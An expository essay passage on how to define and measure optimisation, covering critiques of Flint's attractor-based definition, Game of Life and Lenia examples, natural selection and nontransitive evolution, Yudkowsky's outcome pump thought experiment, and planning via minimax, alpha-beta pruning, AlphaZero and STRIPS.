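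In her review of *The ground of optimization*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that this concept already exists in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of anything whose state changes by a fixed rule, where the target set is called an *attractor*. She also thought the clause about disturbances was redundant, because a system knocked to another point in its basin is equivalent to one that started there. This is true of a single disturbance, but a system that is disturbed repeatedly may never reach the target set, as when someone kicks the ball every few seconds.

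Flint had acknowledged the connection with attractors, so the complaint about novelty is weak. Kosoy's main criticism was that the definition leaves out learning. In her view, an agent can steer any world in a class toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The ball can't do this, because it rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it is in and never reaches the bottom of a different one. She argued that if the definition leaves out learning, "optimisation risk" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, although these call for quite different remedies. She also asked for an example of an AI system that optimises without being an agent, since Flint's example was a tree.

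Another reader had suggested a way to include some of this. Under this proposal, an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimising system for that task. The object is more general the more tasks it can solve and the more varied they are. This includes Kosoy's many worlds, but it also counts an accounting program as solving the task of producing correct accounts, because a bookkeeper who has one tends to end up with correct accounts. The reader noticed this himself, and thought one might require the system to work whatever the human does.

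John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the definition requires time to pass. A program can minimise $(x^2-2)^2$ with algebra, by setting the slope to zero and solving for $x$. This solves the same problem as Flint's loop, but the program writes down the answer once. Nothing moves toward a target, and the program doesn't correct the answer if someone overwrites it.

Even a program that works by gradual improvement may be improving something other than its answer. A program that solves quadratic equations with the usual formula might find the square root using a loop like Flint's. The loop gradually improves its estimate of the square root, and the program then calculates the solutions in one step. Wentworth suspected that much reasoning works like this, so that knowing what each loop optimises might not reveal what the whole system optimises.

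A planner may also work out its answer before anything in the world has moved. One reply to Wentworth was that such a solver relies entirely on its model of the problem, because it gets no chance to correct itself. One could also watch the planner carry out its plan, since that takes time and other people can interfere. But this would assess the planner together with its surroundings, and the algebra program may have no surroundings that matter. Yudkowsky's measure handles the algebra more easily, because it depends only on how good the result is.

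A target set also leaves out the difference between better and worse. A state is either in the set or not, so a crew that finishes everything but the last roof tile counts as having failed as completely as one that never began. Some goals have no target at all. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster, whatever speed they have reached. Flint noticed that his own example of a person making money has the same feature, because there is no highest possible bank balance.

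It seems natural to bring back the preference ordering. Flint hesitated because an ordering makes it harder to say when a system has recovered from a disturbance, and because one can always find some ordering that a system is moving up. He later became more open to the idea, provided there was also some measure of how narrowly the system's behaviour converges.

Alex Altair's version does use an ordering. He starts with a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states and a rule that says which state comes next, and says that optimisation happens when the state climbs the ordering over time. If the system goes from state $x$ to state $y$, the amount of optimisation in bits is

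$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{a state at least as good as } x)}{P(\text{a state at least as good as } y)}$$

where $P$ is the baseline probability. With eight equally likely states, a move from the fourth best to the best scores $\log_2(4/1) = 2$ bits, and sliding back scores −2. A capped bottle standing on a shelf scores nothing, because it isn't going anywhere. Robustness becomes something to measure separately, and is no longer part of what the word means.

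On its page *Optimization*, Dovetail defines an optimising system in the same way. It reserves "optimiser" for a region of the system that the climb can be attributed to, if there is one. The robot would be an optimiser, while the ball in its valley has no such region. The drawback of the definition is that cooling coffee and rolling balls count as optimising again. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail accepts this and treats agents as the more interesting kind. It also says the field has no accepted formal definition yet.

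### Optimisers on a grid

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) applied Flint's terms to John Conway's Game of Life, a world with very simple physics, to see whether the terms could be made exact. The world is an endless grid of cells, each live or dead. On every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rules don't distinguish an agent from its environment, since both are just patterns of live cells.

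Krakovna and Kumar therefore needed a way to ask what the same pattern would do elsewhere. They take a pattern $p$ and a board $c$, called a context, and write $c(p)$ for the board that results from putting the pattern into it. The pattern is *robust* for a target set $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if

$$\text{for every } c \text{ in } C \text{ there is some } n \text{ such that } F^n(c(p)) \text{ is in } P$$

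where $F^n$ means running the rules for $n$ steps. The basin of attraction is then the largest set of contexts for which this holds. Disturbances are part of the context. To test whether a pattern survives a collision on step 50, you start with something on the board that will hit it on step 50.

Four of Flint's examples have counterparts here. A *block*, four live cells in a square, stays still and corresponds to the bottle cap. A *glider* crosses the grid diagonally and, like the satellite, doesn't return to its old path after something deflects it. An *eater* destroys gliders that run into it and then recovers its shape, so many different starting boards end up with an eater and nothing else. It corresponds to the ball in the valley and is their simplest example of an optimising system. A hypothetical eater that moved around looking for things to eat would correspond to the ball with a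 robot.

Their retargetable examples are machines, such as the *glider gun*, which emits a stream of gliders. Rotating the gun can send them into any quarter of the board. People have also built working computers inside the Game of Life, and changing the input on a computer's tape changes the result it produces. But if a small change can give a pattern a new target, a stray glider may cause that change. Krakovna and Kumar therefore suggest that there may be a tradeoff between robustness and retargetability, but leave open how strong it is.

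They first counted the empty board as an optimising system because small clumps of cells dropped onto it die out. They withdrew this when they noticed that such clumps also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify. They also never settled how to measure the size of a target set or a basin. They considered the number of live cells, the area a pattern covers, and the length of the description the set requires, but none was clearly right. Even the block has a small basin, because if you remove one of its four cells, the cell comes back on the next step. Without a measure of size, one can't say exactly how the block differs from the eater.

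### Which attractors are goals?

Philosophers struggled with the ball in the valley long before Flint. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls it the equilibrium problem. The usual signs of a goal are that a system can reach it by different routes and compensates for disturbances, but a marble in a bowl does both. Ernest Nagel tried to rule the marble out by requiring several independent variables. Bedau answers with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, which meets that requirement. Requiring two independent forces that restore the goal doesn't exclude a steel pendulum with a magnet under it. If the forces must also be coordinated, that excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water, a system Bedau regards as really pursuing a goal.

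In his last attempt, Nagel required the balance of forces to come from how the system is built, as in a steam engine whose governor stops regulating once it is unhitched. But a marble in a bowl also meets this condition, because it stops returning to the bottom if you smash the bowl. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work and that the account has to mention what is good. These attempts do fail, but a handful of failures is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

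Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, proposes a criterion based on energy instead. He sees a goal as an attractor of a system far from equilibrium, roughly one that keeps going only while energy flows through it. An animal is such a system, but a marble at rest is not, because it needs no energy. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) adds that the system must gather information about its surroundings and use it to stay viable. It also treats having goals as a matter of degree.

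An experiment by Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, makes the energy condition look too strict. They used Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which cells take any value from 0 to 1 and some patterns glide about like small animals. They blanked out parts of the grid so that no information came from them, and started each of four of these patterns in the middle of ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blank regions or skirt them, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth usually died when it reached one.

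To find out why, the researchers put a blank three-by-three-cell patch at every point on each creature's body. The patches that caused the sharpest turns were next to those that killed the creature or stopped it recovering, and large turns happened only when the creature became badly distorted before recovering. Cool and colleagues explain this by the shape of the basin. The dynamics restore the creature's form but not its heading, so a creature that has nearly died may recover facing another way. These particular creatures happen to turn away from danger, but they could have turned toward it.

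Lenia has no clear counterpart of energy, so Heylighen's condition excludes it. Cool and colleagues suggest that the geometry of basins might instead measure goal-directedness, with marbles at the low end of the scale. They leave the question open, and they tested only four creatures with one kind of disturbance, which is too little to settle it.

For some trained AI systems, researchers can map the basins completely. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does this for systems that learn to reach any named square on a grid. The method follows the system's preferred moves from every square until a square repeats. Each starting square leads to the goal, to another square where the system gets stuck, or into an endless loop. Repeating this for each goal tests Flint's robustness and retargetability together. The method works because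 the grid is small and the same every time, so Kosoy's point about unknown worlds still applies.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that returning to an attractor is too permissive a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all pass it. They also consider where the standard comes from, since a person sets the thermostat's temperature while a cell maintains the conditions of its own existence. They count a system as goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable, and as an agent if it also changes how it deals with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also ground an organism's goals in its self-maintenance, and treat those goals as temporary attractors in its behaviour.

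This works better for organisms than for machines. Flint's robot might wreck itself getting the ball over the barrier, but it would still have been steering. Anticipation, though, distinguishes the robot from the ball in a way that basins alone don't, and it needn't have anything to do with staying alive.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither watching a system's behaviour nor probing its internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. Bedau had already rejected a version of this idea. He wrote that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl doesn't give the marble a goal, and that there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody. The sceptics are right that somebody has to choose which states count as the target and which disturbances to try. But once those are chosen, anyone can disturb the system and check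 whether it returns to the target.

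## Natural selection and the outcome pump: steering without a plan

Natural selection steers without anticipating anything. Genes mutate by chance, and a mutation that helps its carriers leave more descendants becomes common, so later mutations can add to it. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky called this the "non-chance retention of chance mutations". He was answering the question of whether calling a car improbable repeats the creationist argument that shaking atoms in a box would never produce a rabbit. He agreed that it wouldn't, but said creationists leave out a process that keeps what works and builds on it for a few billion years.

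Keeping partial successes can greatly reduce the number of tries needed to reach an unlikely outcome. If you throw twenty coins together, they will all land heads about once in a million throws. If you toss them one at a time and leave each on the table once it lands heads, you will need about forty tosses. Either way, the result represents 20 bits of optimisation compared with a single random throw. The second method works only if each head is worth keeping before the others have landed. Similarly, eyes could evolve because even a patch of light-sensitive skin is some use to an animal.

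In natural selection, the ordering ranks organisms by how many copies of their genes they leave, including copies carried by relatives. Spiders weave webs because earlier spiders that built good webs ate more flies and left more young. Saying that spiders weave webs because webs catch flies is a fair approximation, but taken literally it puts the cause after the effect, since tonight's fly can't have caused the web that catches it.

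Yudkowsky calls such a process *pseudoconsequentialist*. In Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a consequentialist is something that chooses actions for their predicted results. (This is separate from the moral theory of the same name.) A pseudoconsequentialist behaves in some ways as if it did this, but has no explicit model of the world and makes no forecasts. A program that learns the video game Pong by trial and error may be another example. It may simply repeat moves that won before, without predicting what moving the paddle will do. This works because Pong stays the same from one game to the next.

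Natural selection and a planner respond differently when the environment changes. For most of human history, people who wanted sex tended to have children whether or not they wanted children, so selection favoured the desire for sex. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, but the desire remains. A planner whose goal was to leave as many descendants as possible would see the problem as soon as contraceptives went on sale. Natural selection can respond only after some people have left more descendants than others, which takes generations.

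Selection has also produced mechanisms that make up for some of this slowness. Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied knowledge as a product of evolution, called them "vicarious selectors". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. Its sense of taste stands in for natural selection by rejecting the berry before the poison can kill the animal. The animal does this without foresight. It avoids bitterness because bitter things harmed earlier animals, and it won't detect a sweet poison. Selection did eventually produce real consequentialists, since people can work out that a sweet liquid is poisonous without anyone drinking it.

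### Going round in circles

Selection doesn't always move up an ordering, even when every step favours the better competitor. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of finding mates. According to The New York Times (2026), an orange male fights for a large territory and may guard six females. A blue male guards one or two, and a yellow male has no territory and mates in secret with females that other males guard. Orange males take females from blue males, blue males can keep yellow males away, and yellow males get past orange males, which have too much ground to watch. The biologist Barry Sinervo found that orange was the most common colour for a year or two, then yellow, then blue, then orange again.

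Because these changes form a cycle, no ordering can count every one of them as an improvement. We can make sense of each contest by describing it more fully, since being yellow among orange rivals is different from being yellow among blue ones, just as the prisoner's choice depends on whether he has just eaten. But the population still ends up where it started, so on Altair's measure of climbing, the bits gained and lost around any complete loop add up to zero.

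Biologists had long modelled the three colours as coming from three variants of a gene. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two variants. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of one variant, while 42 of the 45 blue males and 16 of the 20 yellow males had at least one copy of the second. They found no genetic difference between the blue and yellow males. Corl and colleagues think a male with the second variant turns blue if he can get a territory and yellow if he can't.

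This seems to make the game last longer. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, a model with three variants lost at least one within 1,000 generations in 91 per cent of trials. A model with two variants, in which 40 per cent of the lizards carrying the blue one turned yellow, lost a variant in only 3 per cent. Three inherited types can also form a loop. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* describes one in which a strain that makes a poison kills a sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows a resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the poison-making strain.

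A line of descent can evolve to be less fit than its own ancestors. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, tested this by thawing frozen samples from a yeast population that had evolved for 1,000 generations. Yeast from generation 335 was 3.8 per cent fitter than the original yeast when the two competed directly, and yeast from generation 1,000 was 1.2 per cent fitter than yeast from generation 335. If these gains had added up, yeast from generation 1,000 would have beaten the original by about 5 per cent, but it often lost.

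The cause was a virus in the yeast that made a poison and also protected its host from it. By generation 335 the virus no longer made the poison, and by generation 1,000 it no longer gave protection either. Losing that protection did the yeast no harm until it competed with its poison-making ancestors. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the original yeast, the latest yeast beat it by 4.3 per cent. The yeast's own genes had improved, but whether it won also depended on what it was competing against.

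The experiment also shows that selection can follow two preference orderings at once. The damaged viruses spread because they outcompeted intact ones inside the cell, even though losing the poison did not measurably benefit the yeast. In nearly half of about 140 populations, useful mutations took over in both the yeast and the virus. Saying that evolution has a preference ordering is therefore a simplification, because the ordering depends on what is reproducing and against which competitors.

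### Trying many things or acting once

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski says that the word "optimisation" covers two different things, which he calls selection and control. A selection process tries candidates one after another and evaluates each. Only the final choice matters, so it can try plenty of bad candidates on the way. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile can correct its course, but it can't fly ten courses and keep the best, and each turn affects which turns are still possible. *Control vs Selection*, a later post by another writer, compares the missile with a device that teleports you anywhere and back, which lets you search for the target by visiting one place after another.

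The distinction affects how we measure optimisation. If a selection process chooses from a known list, we can compare its choice with a random item from the list. The missile follows only one path, so we have to decide what to compare that path with, such as flying straight, turning at random or staying on the ground. The baseline problems described earlier are therefore much worse for control. Demski adds that a controller need not state its goal explicitly, so an observer may have to infer the goal before scoring the controller.

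Demski counts natural selection as selection rather than control. Filtering once can't achieve much, but natural selection filters each generation and then produces new variants of the survivors. It also builds controllers, such as spiders. A spider has only one life, so if it starves where it built its web, it can't go back and try another place.

Demski had trouble finding a precise test to distinguish selection from control, however. One possible test was whether failures along the way count. They don't count for an engineer who tests a thousand designs on a computer and builds the best, but they do for a gambler facing slot machines with unknown odds, because every pull costs money even if it also provides information. By this test natural selection looks like control, since each generation has to survive long enough to breed, but Demski was sure that it was selection. He ended up suspecting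 that the two words describe two ways of analysing a system, and said he was still somewhat confused.

That suspicion seems right, at least for natural selection. A biologist comparing the offspring of different beetles is watching many candidates, while someone asking whether the species will survive the next drought is watching a single attempt. A planner combines the two by trying out candidates in its *world model*, meaning whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions, and then acting once in the world. It can therefore reject a disastrous plan after a little thought, whereas natural selection has to test every bad design on a living animal.

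### How much searching an organism saves

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a way to measure how well organisms search. Yudkowsky's bits depend on how rare a good result is. Their measure depends on how much it costs to get there:

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average amount of time, energy or any other resource needed to reach the goal by random moves, and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the average amount of the same resource the organism uses. An organism that does no better than chance scores 0, and each further point means that it needs a tenth as much of the resource. One point equals about 3.3 bits.

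Their simpler example is a soil amoeba that follows a chemical trail for 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. They estimate from measurements of amoebae wandering without a trail that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster, and $K$ is between 2.18 and 2.30. A different standard formula for random walks halves the random-walk time and lowers $K$ by only 0.3.

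The trip may take longer than 100 seconds. The same paper reports that the amoeba extends a forward protrusion of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If each protrusion moved the whole cell forward by its full length, the trip would take 500 seconds and $K$ would be about 1.5. The amoeba would still be about 35 times faster than chance.

The other example is flatworms placed in barium chloride, which destroys most of their heads within three days. If the worms stay in it, they grow new heads that tolerate it by day 37. The species wouldn't normally have met barium during its evolution, so the worms probably aren't just repeating a response that evolved for the purpose. The activity of about 2,700 gene transcripts rises or falls in the new heads.

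Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a worm needs to change just ten of these together. There are about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose ten from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ years to try them all. The worm takes 37 days, which gives a $K$ of about 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate very conservative, but it depends heavily on untested assumptions. If five genes were enough instead of ten, $K$ would be about 9. If a million combinations would work, $K$ would fall from 21 to about 15. If the blind searcher had to choose its ten genes from all 138,026 sequences in the catalogue, $K$ would rise to about 38. They say that $K$ is only as good as the model of blind search. The amoeba's model is based on observations of how amoebae wander, whereas the flatworm's 21 mostly reflects the size of the search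 space they assumed.

Both figures also leave out the work it took to produce the searcher. The amoeba crosses its 100 micrometres quickly because natural selection acted on its ancestors for a very long time. Leaving this out is reasonable if we want to know how good the amoeba is now, but it means we can't tell from a high $K$ whether the competence came from evolution, learning or planning.

### The outcome pump

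In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined an *outcome pump*, a device that does even less internal processing than an amoeba. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a stated condition holds. If you set it to require heads and then toss a coin, you will see heads. The pump only discards the futures in which the coin comes up tails, without pushing the coin or predicting anything.

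Suppose your elderly mother is in a burning building and you can't go in to get her. You have an outcome pump, which doesn't understand English but can recognise her from a photograph. You set it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which quickly moves her away from the centre.

In mathematical terms, the pump *conditions* a probability distribution, meaning that it rules out some outcomes and scales up the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1. If $P(x)$ is the chance of outcome $x$ without the pump, and $C$ is the condition, then every outcome that meets the condition gets the new probability

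$$P(x \mid C) = \frac{P(x)}{P(C)}$$

and every other outcome gets zero. The outcomes that remain keep the same odds relative to each other. The pump has no way to prefer one of them unless the condition does.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that without the pump your mother has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rescued and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being thrown clear by an explosion that kills her. Otherwise she dies inside. You simplify the setting and require only that she end up outside, which has a probability of 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011. The chance of an explosion is now

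$$\frac{0.001}{0.0011} = \frac{10}{11}$$

or about 91 per cent, which leaves one chance in eleven of a rescue.

The pump has certainly steered, with an optimisation power of $-\log_2 0.0011$, or about 9.8 bits. That figure is the same whether she is rescued or blown up, because both outcomes satisfy the condition. By your own ordering, in which she is no better off dead outside than dead inside, the explosion scores 0 bits and a rescue scores about 13.3. If you had required her to be outside and alive, the pump would have had to produce the rarer outcome you wanted.

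Forbidding explosions instead would remove only one bad route. Suppose the figures above left out a 1 in 5,000 chance that she falls from a window and breaks her neck. With explosions ruled out, the fall has a probability of two thirds and rescue one third. Yudkowsky's pump also has a button to press if you regret the result, and the pump makes futures in which you press it extremely unlikely. In the story, a burning beam falls on you as you reach for the button and kills you, which satisfies the condition that you not press it.

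Some readers have objected that firefighters rescue people far more often than buildings explode. This is a good objection to the simple setting. If a rescue had a 1 in 10 chance and a fatal explosion still had a 1 in 1,000 chance, requiring her to be outside would lead to a rescue about 99 per cent of the time. Requiring something that is already fairly likely changes little, and may be quite safe even if badly worded.

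The setting in the story is more dangerous, because it favours greater distances. If $r(x)$ is the chance of a reset after outcome $x$, the new probability of $x$ is proportional to

$$P(x)\,(1-r(x))$$

For example, a fair coin with a 99 per cent chance of a reset after heads and a 1 per cent chance after tails will end up tails 99 times as often as heads. Suppose, again with invented figures, that time always resets if your mother stays inside. If a firefighter leaves her across the street, it resets with probability 0.999999. If an explosion throws her much further, it resets with probability 0.999. Before any resets, rescue is still 100 times as likely as an explosion, but the explosion is 1,000 times as likely to avoid a reset, so its final probability is again ten elevenths.

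The pump can't reliably produce outcomes that are much less likely than a breakdown of its time machine, because a future in which the machine breaks is also never reset. If the machine has a one in a million chance of failing and you ask for something with a one in a billion chance, you will almost always get a broken machine.

Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes everything you care about. That is too strong for a coin toss, but it is a reasonable warning about rare outcomes or a setting that strongly favours extremes. You would want your mother to be alive, unburnt and not terrified, and you would probably accept the death of the family dog but not of a neighbour. People rarely mention such things to a human rescuer, because the rescuer wouldn't think of blowing up the building. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky said the story is about how much one would have to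 specify to get a good result. He never meant it to show that an AI would fail to understand human values, and the pump isn't an AI.

Your mother's death comes from a badly stated condition and a strong enough push toward meeting it, though nothing in the story wants her dead or even represents her death. Natural selection provides a real case. Some biologists, including V. C. Wynne-Edwards, once argued that selection between groups would favour small populations whose members held back from breeding. When researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals evolved to eat the young, especially young females.

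## A chess program: planning as a search through predicted futures

Unlike natural selection and the outcome pump, a chess program plans. It predicts what different actions would lead to, ranks the results, searches for an action that leads to a high-ranking one, and outputs that action. Arbital lists prediction, ranking and output as parts of consequentialist reasoning, and assumes the search without listing it. Its everyday example is a traveller who doesn't like airports but goes to one in order to be in Oxford later.

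A chess program has all four parts. The rules serve as its world model, because they determine exactly which position each move produces. It ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. It searches by trying out moves and replies in memory, and its output is a single move on the real board. Only the opponent is hard to predict, so programs usually assume that the opponent will always find the best reply.

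### Choosing a move by minimax

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) worked through a small case in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores each of the nine resulting positions, with higher scores for positions that are better for White. In the table below, the last column has Shannon's numbers, and the other scores are invented to fit them.

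| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +2 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, +3 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +5 | −6 |

Move B offers the highest score on the board, +9, but White will get it only if Black blunders. Black wants the lowest score, so B is really worth −7. White should choose A, which guarantees at least +1. Programmers call this procedure *minimax*, because White maximises over moves after Black has minimised over replies:

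$$\max_i \min_j f(i,j)$$

Here $f(i,j)$ is the score of the position after White's move $i$ and Black's reply $j$. To look further ahead, the program scores the position at the end of each line of play and works backward, taking the minimum where Black moves and the maximum where White moves.

The choice depends only on the order of the scores. If the program cubed them all, the three moves would score +1, −343 and −216, and A would still be best. Minimax therefore needs only a preference ordering, although an ordering is no longer enough when the results of a plan are uncertain.

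### The cost of looking ahead

A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves. Looking two moves ahead, one by each side, means examining 900 positions, and looking six ahead means examining $30^6$, or 729 million. At 50,000 positions a second, the speed assumed in the guide *Computer Chess Programming Theory*, the six-move search would take about four hours.

*Alpha-beta pruning* saves most of that work by skipping lines that can't affect the choice. Suppose the program has found that move A is worth +1 and now starts on B. Black's first reply gives +9 and the second gives −7. B can't be worth more than −7 whatever the third reply gives, so the program skips it. It abandons C after one reply. It scores six positions instead of nine and still chooses A.

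If the program had happened to look at Black's best reply to B first, it would have scored only five. To show that a move is worse than one already found, a single strong reply is enough, whereas showing how good a move is requires checking every reply. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the smallest number of final positions that a program must score with $w$ moves at each turn and a depth of $d$:

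$$w^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + w^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The brackets mean that $d/2$ is rounded up in one term and down in the other. For the small table, the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For 30 moves and a depth of six, it gives 27,000 + 27,000 − 1 = 53,999, which cuts the search time from four hours to about a second. A program that can examine 750 million positions can look eleven moves ahead instead of six.

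These savings require the program to try the best moves first. It can't know in advance which moves are best, so it makes a good guess from a shallow search and uses the results to order the moves in a deeper one. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In positions where one strong reply was enough to end the search, the first reply tried was usually strong enough. In the parts of the tree searched most deeply, this happened over 90 per cent of the time.

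Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, and a program that remembers positions needn't search them twice. For chess at a depth of nine, this cut the smallest possible search to about a quarter of its size. Plaat and colleagues found that good programs came close to this reduced minimum, but that they could in principle do much better because some strong replies take far less searching to confirm than others.

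### Standing in for the end of the game

No amount of pruning lets a program search from the opening to checkmate. A move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, so a game of 40 moves a side can go in about $10^{120}$ ways. A program that checked one per microsecond would take about $10^{106}$ years to go through them all. Shannon's figure of "over $10^{90}$ years" is true but far below this. Shannon joked that two players with unlimited intellects would look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

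A program therefore stops after some number of moves and uses an *evaluation function*, which estimates from the position itself how the game is likely to go. Some games have a perfect one. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The player about to move will lose against correct play if every column contains an even number of ones when the pile sizes are written in binary and lined up. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are written 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so that position is lost. With this rule, a program can play perfectly by looking one move ahead.

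Chess has no known rule of this kind, so Shannon proposed an approximate one. It gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the same for the opponent's pieces. It then takes off half a point for each of several pawn weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The king counts for 200, more than everything else together, so no other gain can make up for its loss. The true ranking has only three levels, but a finer scale makes sense for players who make mistakes, because it is much easier to win when a queen ahead than when a pawn ahead.

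Points are only a substitute for winning, and they can mislead. Suppose White has a king and a pawn that has not yet moved, while Black has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen. The points are equal, but Black is winning. Points can also mislead when the search stops too soon. If it stops just after the program's queen has taken a pawn, the program counts a gain of one point, even if the opponent is about to take the queen. Programmers call this the *horizon effect*. The usual remedy is to keep searching captures until none is worth making, and only then evaluate the position.

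AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned its evaluation function by playing against itself. As Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, explain, its neural network takes a position and produces an estimate of the final result, along with a probability for each move. The search uses both to decide where to look. It follows one line at a time, and at each position it takes the move with the highest value of

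$$Q + C\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the average estimate from the lines already searched beyond that move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has passed through the position, and $n$ is the number of times it has taken this move. $C$ sets how much the search explores.

For example, suppose $C$ is 1 and the search has passed through a position 100 times. One move has an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.4 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.5 + 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.57. A second move has an average of 0.3, a probability of 0.3 and five visits, so it scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 10/6 = 0.8. The search looks at the second move next. In a serious game, AlphaZero finally plays the move that the search has visited most. AlphaZero averages its estimates, so their sizes matter as well as their order.

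Good evaluation functions have reduced the need for search but haven't removed it. If AlphaZero plays the move its network ranks highest, without searching, its Elo rating drops by 1,000 points. At that gap, the weaker player can expect about one point from 300 games. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) also recorded mistakes that two leading engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, make in endgames when they search little or not at all. Some chess networks do look ahead internally, however, without a programmed search.

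### Planning outside games

The number of possible plans grows just as fast without an opponent. With four possible actions at each step, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible ten-step plans. If only one of them works, finding it is 20 bits of optimisation relative to choosing a plan at random. If a thousand work, finding one is only about 10 bits. A computer can easily try a million plans, but with forty steps there would be about $10^{24}$.

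In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a program called the General Problem Solver, which ignored most possible plans by using *means-ends analysis*. The program compared the present state with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce a difference between them. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon gave the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so he has to telephone the shop. He works out that he should call without considering the thousands of other things he could do that morning.

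In *backward chaining*, a planner starts from the goal, works out what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, and continues until it reaches something it can do now. This helps most when few actions lead to the goal but many are possible at the start. Chimpanzees may be able to do it. Döhl (1970) put food in a locked transparent box, the key to that box in another locked transparent box, and so on for five boxes. A second series of five led to nothing. Given two keys, chimpanzees learned to choose the one that started the series leading to food. They could have done this by working backward from the food or by following each series forward, so the experiment is better evidence of looking ahead than of backward chaining.

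STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, gave problems like these a standard form. It describes a state by listing the conditions that are true. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before you can take it, and *postconditions*, which it makes true or false. To unlock a door, you must have the key, and afterwards the door is unlocked. Posting the key back through the owner's letterbox makes "you have the key" false. If your goals are to unlock the door and return the key, you have to do them in that order. A planner that handles each goal separately may return the key first and then have no way to unlock the door.

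Actions that make conditions false also make planning very hard in the worst case. If actions could only make conditions true, no plan would need more steps than there are conditions. When actions can undo each other's effects, the shortest plan may be far longer. Thirty true-or-false conditions give over a billion possible states, and a plan might have to pass through a large share of them.

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

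Planning needs little memory because a computer can repeatedly split the problem in half. To find out whether a plan of up to a billion steps exists, it tries every possible halfway state and checks whether it can reach that state in half a billion steps and the goal in another half a billion. It checks each half the same way. About 30 halvings reduce the plan to single steps, so the computer never has to remember more than a few dozen states. But it may have to repeat these checks an astronomical number of times.

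Bylander found very few kinds of problem that a computer can always solve quickly. One is a slightly modified version of stacking blocks, in which you can put every block on the table and then build the stacks you want from the bottom up. Finding the shortest way to stack the blocks is much harder. He remarked that means-ends analysis seems to have trouble with all of these easy kinds except problems whose actions have no preconditions. Even block-stacking seems to need a lot of forward search. The limits of the easy cases are still not fully known. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies actions with one precondition and one effect, but does not settle exactly how hard planning with them is.

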